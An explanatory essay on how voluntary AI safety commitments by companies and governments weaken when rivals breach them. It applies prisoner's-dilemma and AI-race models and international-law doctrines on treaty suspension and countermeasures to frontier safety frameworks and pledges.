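# How voluntary AI safety commitments erode when rivals break them

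## What the commitments are, and three ways to respond when a rival breaks one

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published a policy in which it committed to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that some of the policy's higher requirements were "very hard to meet unilaterally".

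Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies or governments to limit the risks of advanced AI, though no law requires them to do so. Most of the important ones date from 2023 or later. They include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the files that make up a trained model, and withholding a model that its developer cannot make safe. Keeping these commitments takes time and money, while much of the benefit goes to everyone, including competitors. A company that keeps its word while a rival does not may therefore bear the full burden and lose ground while barely reducing the danger. States have faced this problem for centuries with weapons treaties and the rules of war. International law has fairly definite doctrines about what one party may do once another has broken a shared rule, but AI companies have nothing comparable.

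### Forms of commitment, and who can enforce them

The simplest commitment is one company's pledge about its own conduct. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes the pledge in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and finds it hopelessly small. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The 14-day wait is a commitment because Anthropic can later fail to keep it, whereas the delay is a decision about one model and doesn't bind the company afterwards.

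Nobody outside the company can compel it to keep such a pledge unless the company gives someone a role. Anthropic has done a little of this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes an anonymous channel through which staff can flag violations and a yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its main procedures. Customers, employees and journalists can also embarrass a company that breaks its promise. In principle, a consumer-protection agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission could treat a false public promise as deception.

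The most significant pledges of this kind are frontier safety frameworks, which are published company policies that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. California, New York and the European Union now require the leading developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These laws make the duty to have a framework enforceable, but each company still chooses much of what goes into its own.

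Frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a set level of dangerous ability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses two levels, High and Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet that description.

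The threshold had practical effects before the announcement. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, which gives some idea of how much computing a competitor saves by not monitoring.

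It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic reported that some of its models had clearly come close to one, but it was unsure whether they had passed it. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those results don't establish that the risk is high, and slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models were available. A competitor who suspects that a company has ignored its own threshold faces the same uncertainty with less information.

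In a joint pledge, several companies make the same commitments at once. The White House commitments of July 2023 were the first prominent example in AI. The law firm Jones Day, in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), lists the seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and calls the commitments non-binding. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. In the text of the pledge, the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies state that they intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The pledge covers only models more powerful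 than any on the market at the time. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's database entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Most recently, on 29 September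 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord as morally binding and as leaving the way open to legislation.

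Signatories cannot sue one another for breaking these pledges. The governments that convened the companies can complain, and so can the other signatories, but competition law limits how far rivals can go in agreeing on shared restraints, let alone in punishing a company that breaks its pledge.

A company can also make its pledge conditional on what others do. Anthropic's February 2026 policy separates the safeguards it will keep whatever competitors do, such as its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, from more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will adopt the stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. A condition can also lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic pledged to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards prove more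 effective, provided the cost is comparable. Outsiders have more trouble holding a company to a conditional pledge than to an unconditional one, because they must first show that the condition has been met, and the company itself judges whether it has.

States make commitments too, and the weakest form is the political declaration, a joint statement of intentions that creates no legal duty. The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies in response. The text sets no limits or deadlines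 and provides for no inspections, so a state that ignored it would face little more than criticism from other diplomats. Later declarations have moved away from safety; the trade publication MeriTalk noted that the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 emphasised voluntary measures led by industry.

A treaty creates legal obligations between states. If one state breaks it, the others can protest, suspend some of their own obligations under certain conditions, or go to an international court if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. Some treaties also set up an inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, has a standing organisation that inspects factories and stockpiles. Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states follow them in the belief that law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The protection of diplomats was a customary rule long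 before any general treaty covered it. States enforce customary rules much as they enforce treaties, and these rules also bind states that never signed anything. None of the AI instruments described so far is a treaty or a customary rule, and even those would normally apply to companies only through national law.

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out a programme that moves through several of these forms. In it, he committed Anthropic on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. He then called for common standards among companies in democratic countries and for as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. Some of the standards would need government help because of legal obstacles. The evaluators come first because without them nobody could verify the rest. OpenAI proposed standards across the laboratories in *People must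 remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Amodei's 14-day pledge. Until companies adopt this proposal as a joint pledge, nobody can break it, and a company that stays out defects only in the broader sense of declining to join a restraint that others keep.

### Retaliating, making excuses, and treating the rule as dead

Two bakers on the same street agree to close on Sundays so that both can have a day off. One opens on a Sunday anyway and does very good business. The following Sunday the other opens too.

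She may be retaliating. In that case she thinks the agreement still stands, she wants him to lose what he gained by breaking it, and she will close again as soon as he does. Or she may be making an excuse, admitting that she promised to close but saying he can't complain because he opened first. Or she may think the agreement is over, in which case she has broken nothing and needs no excuse.

In each case, a passer-by sees only that her shop is open on Sunday. To tell the cases apart, the passer-by would need to know whether she had told her rival what would make her stop, whether she opened for longer than he did, and above all what she does on the first Sunday after he closes again. She may not be sure herself which response she is making. She could easily start by retaliating, find that Sunday trade is profitable, and a year later justify staying open by saying that nobody closes on Sundays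 any more.

International law has a doctrine for each of these responses. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take temporarily to make another state stop its breach. The older name is reprisal, which lawyers now use mostly for unlawful acts in war meant to make the enemy obey the law. If the baker opens on Sundays because her rival did, she is suspending the same obligation he broke, which is called reciprocity in kind. She could also retaliate by breaking a different promise, such as one to lend him her spare oven. *Tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", is the defence that the accuser, or the other side, did the same thing. Desuetude is the loss of a rule's force through long disuse or unopposed breach.

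Retaliation and *tu quoque* both assume that the rule is still good, because retaliation aims to restore compliance and *tu quoque* excuses a breach. Desuetude denies that the rule is still good. Retaliation differs from the other two in what it means for the rule's future, because only the retaliator has named a condition for following the rule again. A party that relies on *tu quoque* has no particular reason ever to return to it.

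Observers already expect AI companies to use a rival's breach as an excuse. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that others would use its 2026 revision "as an excuse to weaken their commitments" without adding anything in return. Anthropic itself argued that the higher safeguards might be impossible without others taking part, and it accused no rival of a breach.

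### Breach, suspension, withdrawal and rewriting

All three responses presuppose that somebody has broken a commitment, and people often use "broken" for conduct that is something else.

A developer breaches a commitment when it fails to keep it while it is still in force. At the Bletchley summit, four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Whether that was a breach or only a delay depends on exactly what they had agreed to do, and by when. A failure to publish a document is easier to judge. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation group METR, listed six companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments and had not yet published a framework.

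In a lawful suspension, a party temporarily stops performing on a ground that the commitment or the surrounding law allows, while the commitment stays in place. Treaty law permits this after certain serious breaches by the other side. Anthropic's earlier policy had a private equivalent, an escape clause under which the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones. A party that suspends on a genuine ground has not broken the commitment, so any dispute is about whether the ground was genuine.

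Formal withdrawal ends a party's participation openly, usually after notice. A state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, must give three months' notice and describe the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw. Neither the 2023 White House text nor the Seoul text contains a procedure for withdrawing, so a company that wanted to leave would have to announce it in its own way or stop complying.

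The particular risk of a unilateral pledge is that the company can rewrite it overnight, whereas a state cannot amend a treaty by itself. Conduct that broke the old version then complies with the new one. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from the original of September 2023 to version 3.4. Frequent revision doesn't prove bad faith, since the risks change quickly and some revisions tighten the rules. But it matters a great deal whether the company announces the change. Anthropic published its reasons for revising its policy in February 2026, so critics could dispute them, and OpenAI gave notice in August 2026 that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as release. If a company changes the wording quietly, a rival or regulator who checks its conduct against the current version will find no breach, and only someone who kept the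 old version can see that the company dropped a promise.

The Seoul commitments say that signatories' approaches "may evolve", but require the companies to explain any change and their reasons publicly. A signatory that quietly rewrites its approach therefore breaches the commitments. It is less clear whether an openly explained change can also be a breach, because the provision covers the companies' approaches to all the numbered paragraphs, including the promise not to deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below the thresholds. The more natural reading is that a company may change how it keeps this promise but may not drop it, though a company might claim that it may drop the promise as long as it explains why. Even on the more natural reading, a company has plenty of room, because it sets its own thresholds and can raise them without breaking the letter of the promise.

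## When retaliation restores cooperation and when it spreads the breach

Even when a breach is obvious, the other parties have to decide how to respond. Game theorists have studied that decision mainly through the prisoner's dilemma, which is the situation of the two bakers who agreed to close on Sundays. Suppose each gets 3 points for a Sunday when both close. If only one opens, that baker gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both open, they split the trade, lose their day off and get 1 each. The usual letters for these payoffs are T for temptation (5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Each baker scores more by opening, whatever the other does, so on a single Sunday both open and get 1 each instead of 3.

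### Two parties who meet again

The bakers meet every week, so a breach this Sunday can lower a baker's payoff next Sunday. How much that matters depends on δ (delta), the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It runs from 0, for someone who cares only about this round, to nearly 1. It reflects both the player's impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

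Suppose each baker closes until the other opens, and from then on opens for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A baker who keeps the agreement gets 3 every week, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A baker who breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every later week, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

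Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy: close on the first Sunday, then do whatever the other baker did the Sunday before. A cheat can exploit this mildness by opening, sitting out one week of punishment and opening again, which brings in 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Each pair of weeks is then worth 5 + 0δ, against 3 + 3δ for keeping the agreement. Tit-for-tat therefore deters alternating play only when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

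A larger payoff for cheating raises both thresholds, but it raises tit-for-tat's much more. If T rises from 5 to 5.5, grim trigger needs a δ of 0.56 and tit-for-tat needs 0.83. At T = 6, grim trigger needs 0.6, but tit-for-tat needs 1, because a baker who alternates between cheating and being punished now averages 3 a week, the same as an honest baker.

A shorter horizon lowers δ but doesn't change the thresholds. A baker with a patience of 0.95 who sees a 40% chance that the street will shut down before next Sunday has a δ of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, which is enough for grim trigger but too little for tit-for-tat. If both bakers know which Sunday is the last, neither has a reason to close on it. Neither then has a reason to close on the Sunday before, and so on back to the first. An AI company that expects the first developer of some very powerful system to gain a permanent lead may believe it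 is near the last round.

Slow detection also weakens deterrence, because a round lasts as long as the parties need to notice a breach and respond. Suppose a company discounts the future by 3% a month. If rivals catch a breach within a month, its δ is 0.97. If they take a year, δ is 0.69, barely enough for tit-for-tat. At 18 months it is 0.58, and at two years it is 0.48, too low for even the threat of permanent retaliation to deter a breach. Outside evaluators who report quickly can therefore strengthen a commitment without adding any penalty.

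### Mistakes, and how much to forgive

These calculations assume that each side sees correctly what the other did. Suppose one baker leaves his lights on while cleaning, and the other thinks he is open. She opens the next Sunday. He responds by opening the Sunday after, but by then she has closed again because he was closed the week before. They keep taking turns punishing each other until a second mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both open every week, which only another mistake can end. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players cooperate half the time and average 2.25 points a week instead of 3. If mistakes are rarer, they just take longer to reach that average. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". Grim trigger does even worse, since one misread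 Sunday ends the agreement for good.

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity, and he showed that a player can be generous without inviting exploitation. The bakers' payoffs set a limit on this generosity. If a baker overlooks a breach with probability g, the other gains 2 points by cheating once and loses 3 points the next week with probability 1 − g. The threat of retaliation deters cheating as long as 3δ(1 − g) is at least 2. A baker can therefore forgive a very patient rival about one time in three, but only one time in six if δ is 0.8, and never if δ is 2/3. Even a little forgiveness helps a lot. If each player errs 1% of the time, two who forgive one breach in ten cooperate about 92% of the time, and two who forgive one in three cooperate about 97% of the time.

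Tit-for-tat became famous by winning computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. He and Jianzhong Wu later tested several ways to cope with accidental mistakes, or noise, in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to mistakes. Against players who had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation faster. In this version, a player who breaks the rule by accident accepts the punishment without hitting back. People seem to react much as the programs did. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, reports experiments in which errors lowered cooperation when the partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and it recommends generosity.

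AI companies should expect many accidental breaches because it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that breaks its commitment on purpose will also call it a mistake, so a forgiving rival needs to keep count of the breaches.

### When more than two have promised

When an agreement has only two bakers, retaliation falls on the one who broke it. But suppose five companies have promised to withhold models they cannot make safe, and one releases such a model. If a second releases one to punish the first, the three that kept their promise now face two unsafe models and two rivals selling what they are holding back. They also see two breaches, because from outside the retaliation looks much like the original breach.

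*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a community whose members change partners over time can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only his own experience. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain that a player whom one partner cheats then cheats every later partner, so the bad behaviour spreads through the population. Fear of starting this spread deters people from cheating. But the punishment falls mostly on people who did nothing wrong, and if someone does start it, by miscalculation or by accident, the same mechanism destroys the cooperation it was meant to protect.

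Retaliation can work better in smaller groups. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note in *Sustaining Cooperation* that threatening to exclude or punish an individual works well where members can observe one another accurately, and that contagion, where a breach spreads through the group, is characteristic of large groups with little information. The leading AI developers fit neither case neatly, because there are few of them but they see little of what goes on inside one another's laboratories.

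A breach can also spread when nobody means to punish anyone, because some parties will keep a promise only while enough others do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square with riot thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the person who broke the window.

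Five companies with a shared commitment can behave in the same way. Suppose the first will quit even if no others have, the second once one other has, the third once two have, the fourth once three have, and the fifth once all four others have.

| Company | Quits once this many others have | Outcome | Quits once this many others have (B changed) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | quits | 0 | quits |
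| B | 1 | quits | 2 | stays |
| C | 2 | quits | 2 | stays |
| D | 3 | quits | 3 | stays |
| E | 4 | quits | 4 | stays |

Because one company is slightly more patient, four companies keep the commitment. Granovetter concluded that one should not infer people's attitudes from what the crowd did. An industry in which every company has dropped its safeguards may be no more reckless, on average, than one in which a single company did.

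However, the gap that saves the commitment is fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the result depend less on such gaps. In the five-company example, any of the four remaining companies might quit for its own reasons, such as a change of chief executive. Two companies would then have quit, so B or C would follow, and then the rest. If each of the four has a 2% chance of quitting this way in any quarter, the chance that the commitment collapses within three years is about 62%. Because a second breach can lead the other companies to quit, preventing it is worth more effort than its direct harm suggests.

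Experiments can test whether real people have thresholds of this kind. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or pay into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each member, so the group gained 1.6 while the contributor got back only 0.4. Each student stated how much they would pay in for each possible average contribution by the others. About half paid in more when the others did, but typically somewhat less than the others' average. Roughly 30% paid nothing whatever the others did. Because many people contribute slightly less than the others' average, cooperation can decay without anyone turning against it. If everybody matches 90% of the last round's average, contributions fall to about a third of their starting level in ten rounds.

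Players in that game can punish a free rider only by contributing less themselves, and this reciprocity in kind hurts the whole group. Fehr and Gächter (2000) added a targeted alternative. Their subjects played ten rounds of a similar game without punishment and ten in which, after seeing each member's contribution, they could spend their own money to cut a particular member's earnings by 10% per punishment point. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, average contributions were 19% of the tokens without punishment and 58% with it. In groups that stayed together, they were 38% and 85%. The subjects were students playing for small sums, not companies, but the difference is large, and it comes from letting people punish a free rider while still contributing themselves. States can do something similar through countermeasures, within legal limits. AI companies have few ways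 to hurt a rival without lowering their own safeguards.

### Races to build powerful AI

The best-known model of an AI race leaves out retaliation. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

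Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. With n teams, the cut also raises the risk of disaster by the size of the cut in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, both teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. With five teams and the same enmity and µ, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60%.

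Information about capabilities can make this worse. In the two-team case, if each team knows its own capability, the risk rises from zero to one in three, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate. If each also knows the other's capability, the risk is five in twelve. The stronger team then takes only the precautions its lead allows, which are few when the lead is narrow. Halving the enmity lowers the five-in-twelve risk to about 23%. With low enmity and a small µ, however, the teams can be safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

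The teams in the model choose once and at the same time, so none can respond to a rival's choice. Economists have recently changed that and other parts of the model. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, kept the single choice but made each firm divide limited resources between speed and safety. Firms shift towards speed when the same resources are split among more of them, and above a certain market size they race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement among rivals can limit the contest but can do little about impatience.

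*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed and observe each other's. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

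The result depends on the effective hazard rate, a measure of how dangerous racing is. Below (1 − g)(α − β), joint pacing cannot last, because each firm does better to race whatever its rival does. Above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing by both firms is no longer stable. Between the two values, either joint pacing or perpetual racing can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example, the hazard is 0.9 and the leader faces a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races at once. It therefore races, although both firms would prefer that both paced.

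Fudenberg and Koh also asked when the threat to race for ever after any departure can sustain pacing. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, it can sustain pacing exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing. This is the grim trigger again, but here danger strengthens the threat, because each firm loses more from a more dangerous race.

In a version of the model where firms hide new capabilities until deployment, a one-year delay with g = 1/2 lets a cheat build a lead worth six months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. More information therefore makes the world safer in this model. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite in a model where teams choose only once, so knowing a rival's strength only tells a team how many corners to cut. When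 play continues, a firm that can see what its rival is doing can hold back without fear of learning too late that the rival has cheated.

### Whether a reckless rival is worth copying

So far we have assumed that a company gains by copying a rival that cuts corners. We now add to the original payoffs an expected loss of h from accidents caused by skipping a safeguard. How this changes the incentive to copy depends on who bears the loss.

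| Who bears the accident cost | h below 1 | h between 1 and 2 | h above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company that cut corners | Prisoner's dilemma | Cut corners only if the rival doesn't | Stay careful whatever the rival does |
| Everyone, and each careless company adds h | Prisoner's dilemma | Cut corners only if the rival doesn't | Stay careful whatever the rival does |
| Everyone, and a second careless company adds nothing | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stay careful only if the rival does |

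If the company bears its own accidents and h is 1.5, copying a reckless rival earns it 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while staying careful earns 0. Matching the rival would leave the company worse off, so its threat to do so isn't very credible. This fits ordinary accidents quite well. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files, for example, that company loses the customer. The harm is also private in the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where two companies compete for a prize of 100. Unsafe steps are always better within a round, but a company's unsafe steps add to the risk of a setback that can strike only the winner.

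*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) stresses that a misaligned AI would harm the winner and loser of the race alike, so a company's own caution doesn't protect it from a rival's carelessness. Suppose the rival has already made the danger as large as it can be. If h is the harm and 1 is the gain from being careless, a careful company gets −h and a careless one gets 1 − h, so copying the rival is always better for the company. This is the marginal risk argument in its purest form, and it assumes the second company adds no risk. That assumption is nearly always false when the risks are small and independent. If each company has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance with two companies is 9.75%, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. The argument is stronger when the first company is already close to certain to cause a disaster, or when whoever wins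 the race determines what happens to everyone.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that only the winner's AI matters. Building while the rival pauses is then worthwhile only if the expected gain from winning safely exceeds the expected loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the break-even risk of doom is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Above that level the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In the comments, the essay's author grants that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, pausing may be best whatever the rival does.

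Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, draw a similar map for two states, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma covers only part of one region, where the states are nearly level and fear losing the race more than catastrophe. In other regions, both pause without an agreement, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In the remaining region, the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to catch up, and a threat by the leader to resume racing would be hard to believe. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing. Their evidence for the growth is mostly opinion polls and expert statements, which don't directly show what governments would do.

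In a stag hunt, a company that starts racing after a rival's breach is mainly protecting itself and will stop again if it believes the rival has stopped, so proof matters more than punishment. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that can each stop for good. When the danger is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. If the firms also suspect strongly enough that the other is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a middling level of trust, faster news can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still.

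## Retaliation the law permits: treaty suspension, countermeasures and reprisals

A state that feels cheated can do many unfriendly things without breaking any promise. It can recall its ambassador, stop sending aid, or refuse to trade if no treaty requires it to. Lawyers call this retorsion, and a state needs no legal reason for it. A state does need a legal reason to answer a breach by withholding something it owes, as players in the prisoner's dilemma do when they stop cooperating. In peacetime, it can suspend the treaty that the other side broke or take a countermeasure. In war, it may occasionally resort to a reprisal.

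### Which promises depend on the other side

How far a state may retaliate depends partly on the kind of promise involved. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer who drafted early versions of the law of treaties for the United Nations in the 1950s, sorted treaty obligations into classes that lawyers still use.

Some treaties with many members are bundles of exchanges between pairs of countries. If one of thirty members of a trade treaty puts an illegal duty on Portuguese wine, the duty harms Portugal but hardly affects the others. Portugal can withdraw some of the concessions it made to that country without changing its dealings with the rest.

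An interdependent obligation makes sense for each party only if all the others keep it. Fitzmaurice's main example was disarmament, but the same is true of a fishing ban. If six countries agree to stop fishing for five years so that the cod can recover, and one sends out its fleet anyway, it catches the fish the other five have left. Withdrawing a benefit from that country alone doesn't help the other five much.

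An absolute obligation is a duty that a state owes regardless of what other states do. A government that promises not to kill prisoners does not make that promise in exchange for anything. If its enemy kills prisoners and it responds in kind, the victims are surrendered soldiers who had no say in their government's crime.

### Suspending the treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets out the general rules for treaties. Article 60 covers what the other parties may do after a material breach. A state commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty without a ground that the Convention recognises, or if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

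When a treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or terminate it, in whole or in part. With more parties, Article 60 follows Fitzmaurice's classes fairly closely. A party that the breach specially affects, such as the Portuguese wine exporters' government, may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. The innocent parties may suspend or end the treaty for everyone only by unanimous agreement. For treaties in which one material breach radically changes every party's position, Article 60(2)(c) lets any innocent party suspend the treaty "with respect to itself" without asking the others.

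Suppose ten states agree to scrap a type of missile and one of them goes on building it. Suspending the ban only towards the offender would not help a neighbour, because any missile it built would still breach its obligations to the other eight. Article 60(2)(c) lets it suspend the ban towards all nine, so it can build missiles lawfully. Each of the other eight can cite the original breach and do the same. All ten states could therefore abandon the ban one after another, like the people in Granovetter's crowd, with only the first acting unlawfully.

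The drafters accepted this because it seemed better than making a state stay disarmed beside a rival that had armed in breach of the treaty until all the other parties agreed to release it. A single party can only suspend the treaty, not end it, and during the suspension it must not obstruct the treaty's return to force. Article 65 requires it to notify the other parties and, unless the matter is specially urgent, give them three months to object. But the definition of a material breach is a weak limit. Read literally, it depends on how important the broken provision is, not on how badly the state broke it, so a party could in principle suspend a missile ban over a single banned missile.

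By contrast, a party may not suspend an absolute obligation in response to any breach. Article 60(5) applies this rule to provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character, and gives the ban on reprisals against protected people as an example. Governments added this paragraph at the Vienna conference by 88 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

### Countermeasures, step by step

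Suspending a treaty pauses a state's obligation under it, while a countermeasure leaves the obligation in force but excuses the state for temporarily not performing it. Article 22 of the Articles on State Responsibility (International Law Commission, 2001) provides this excuse, and Articles 49 to 54 set its conditions. The Commission, a UN body of jurists that codifies international law, completed the Articles after decades of work. They are not a treaty, but governments and courts regularly rely on them.

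The first condition for countermeasures is that the other state has actually broken an international obligation. An honest belief that it did so isn't enough. The Commission wrote that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". If it has misread the facts or the law, its retaliation is itself a wrongful act.

A countermeasure must also be directed at the state responsible for the original breach, because it excuses a breach only towards that state. Third countries may suffer side effects, as when a company goes bankrupt because its government has lost a trade agreement, but they have no complaint unless the retaliating state also owed them the duty it broke. This limit matters a great deal for interdependent obligations. In the missile example, a state that rebuilt its missiles as a countermeasure against the state that cheated would still be breaking its promise to eight innocent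 parties. To be released from that promise, it would need to invoke Article 60(2)(c) and follow the required procedure.

Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the other state to stop and make amends, announce that it has decided to take them, and offer to negotiate. It can take these steps close together or even at the same time. Urgent measures that preserve the injured state's rights are an exception, because a government that expects retaliation can quickly empty its foreign bank accounts. The injured state could therefore freeze those accounts temporarily before giving warning.

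Article 51 also requires the response to be proportionate, or "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights are at stake. The Commission chose this positive test because it thought that forbidding only clearly excessive retaliation would give states too much latitude.

The injured state need not break the same rule as the other side. The Commission considered limiting countermeasures to responses in kind but decided against it. The injured state may have nothing similar to withhold, or may already have performed its side of the bargain. Such a limit would also favour a state that committed outrages its victim was unwilling to copy. But a state can more easily show that its response is proportionate if it suspends the same duty or a closely related one.

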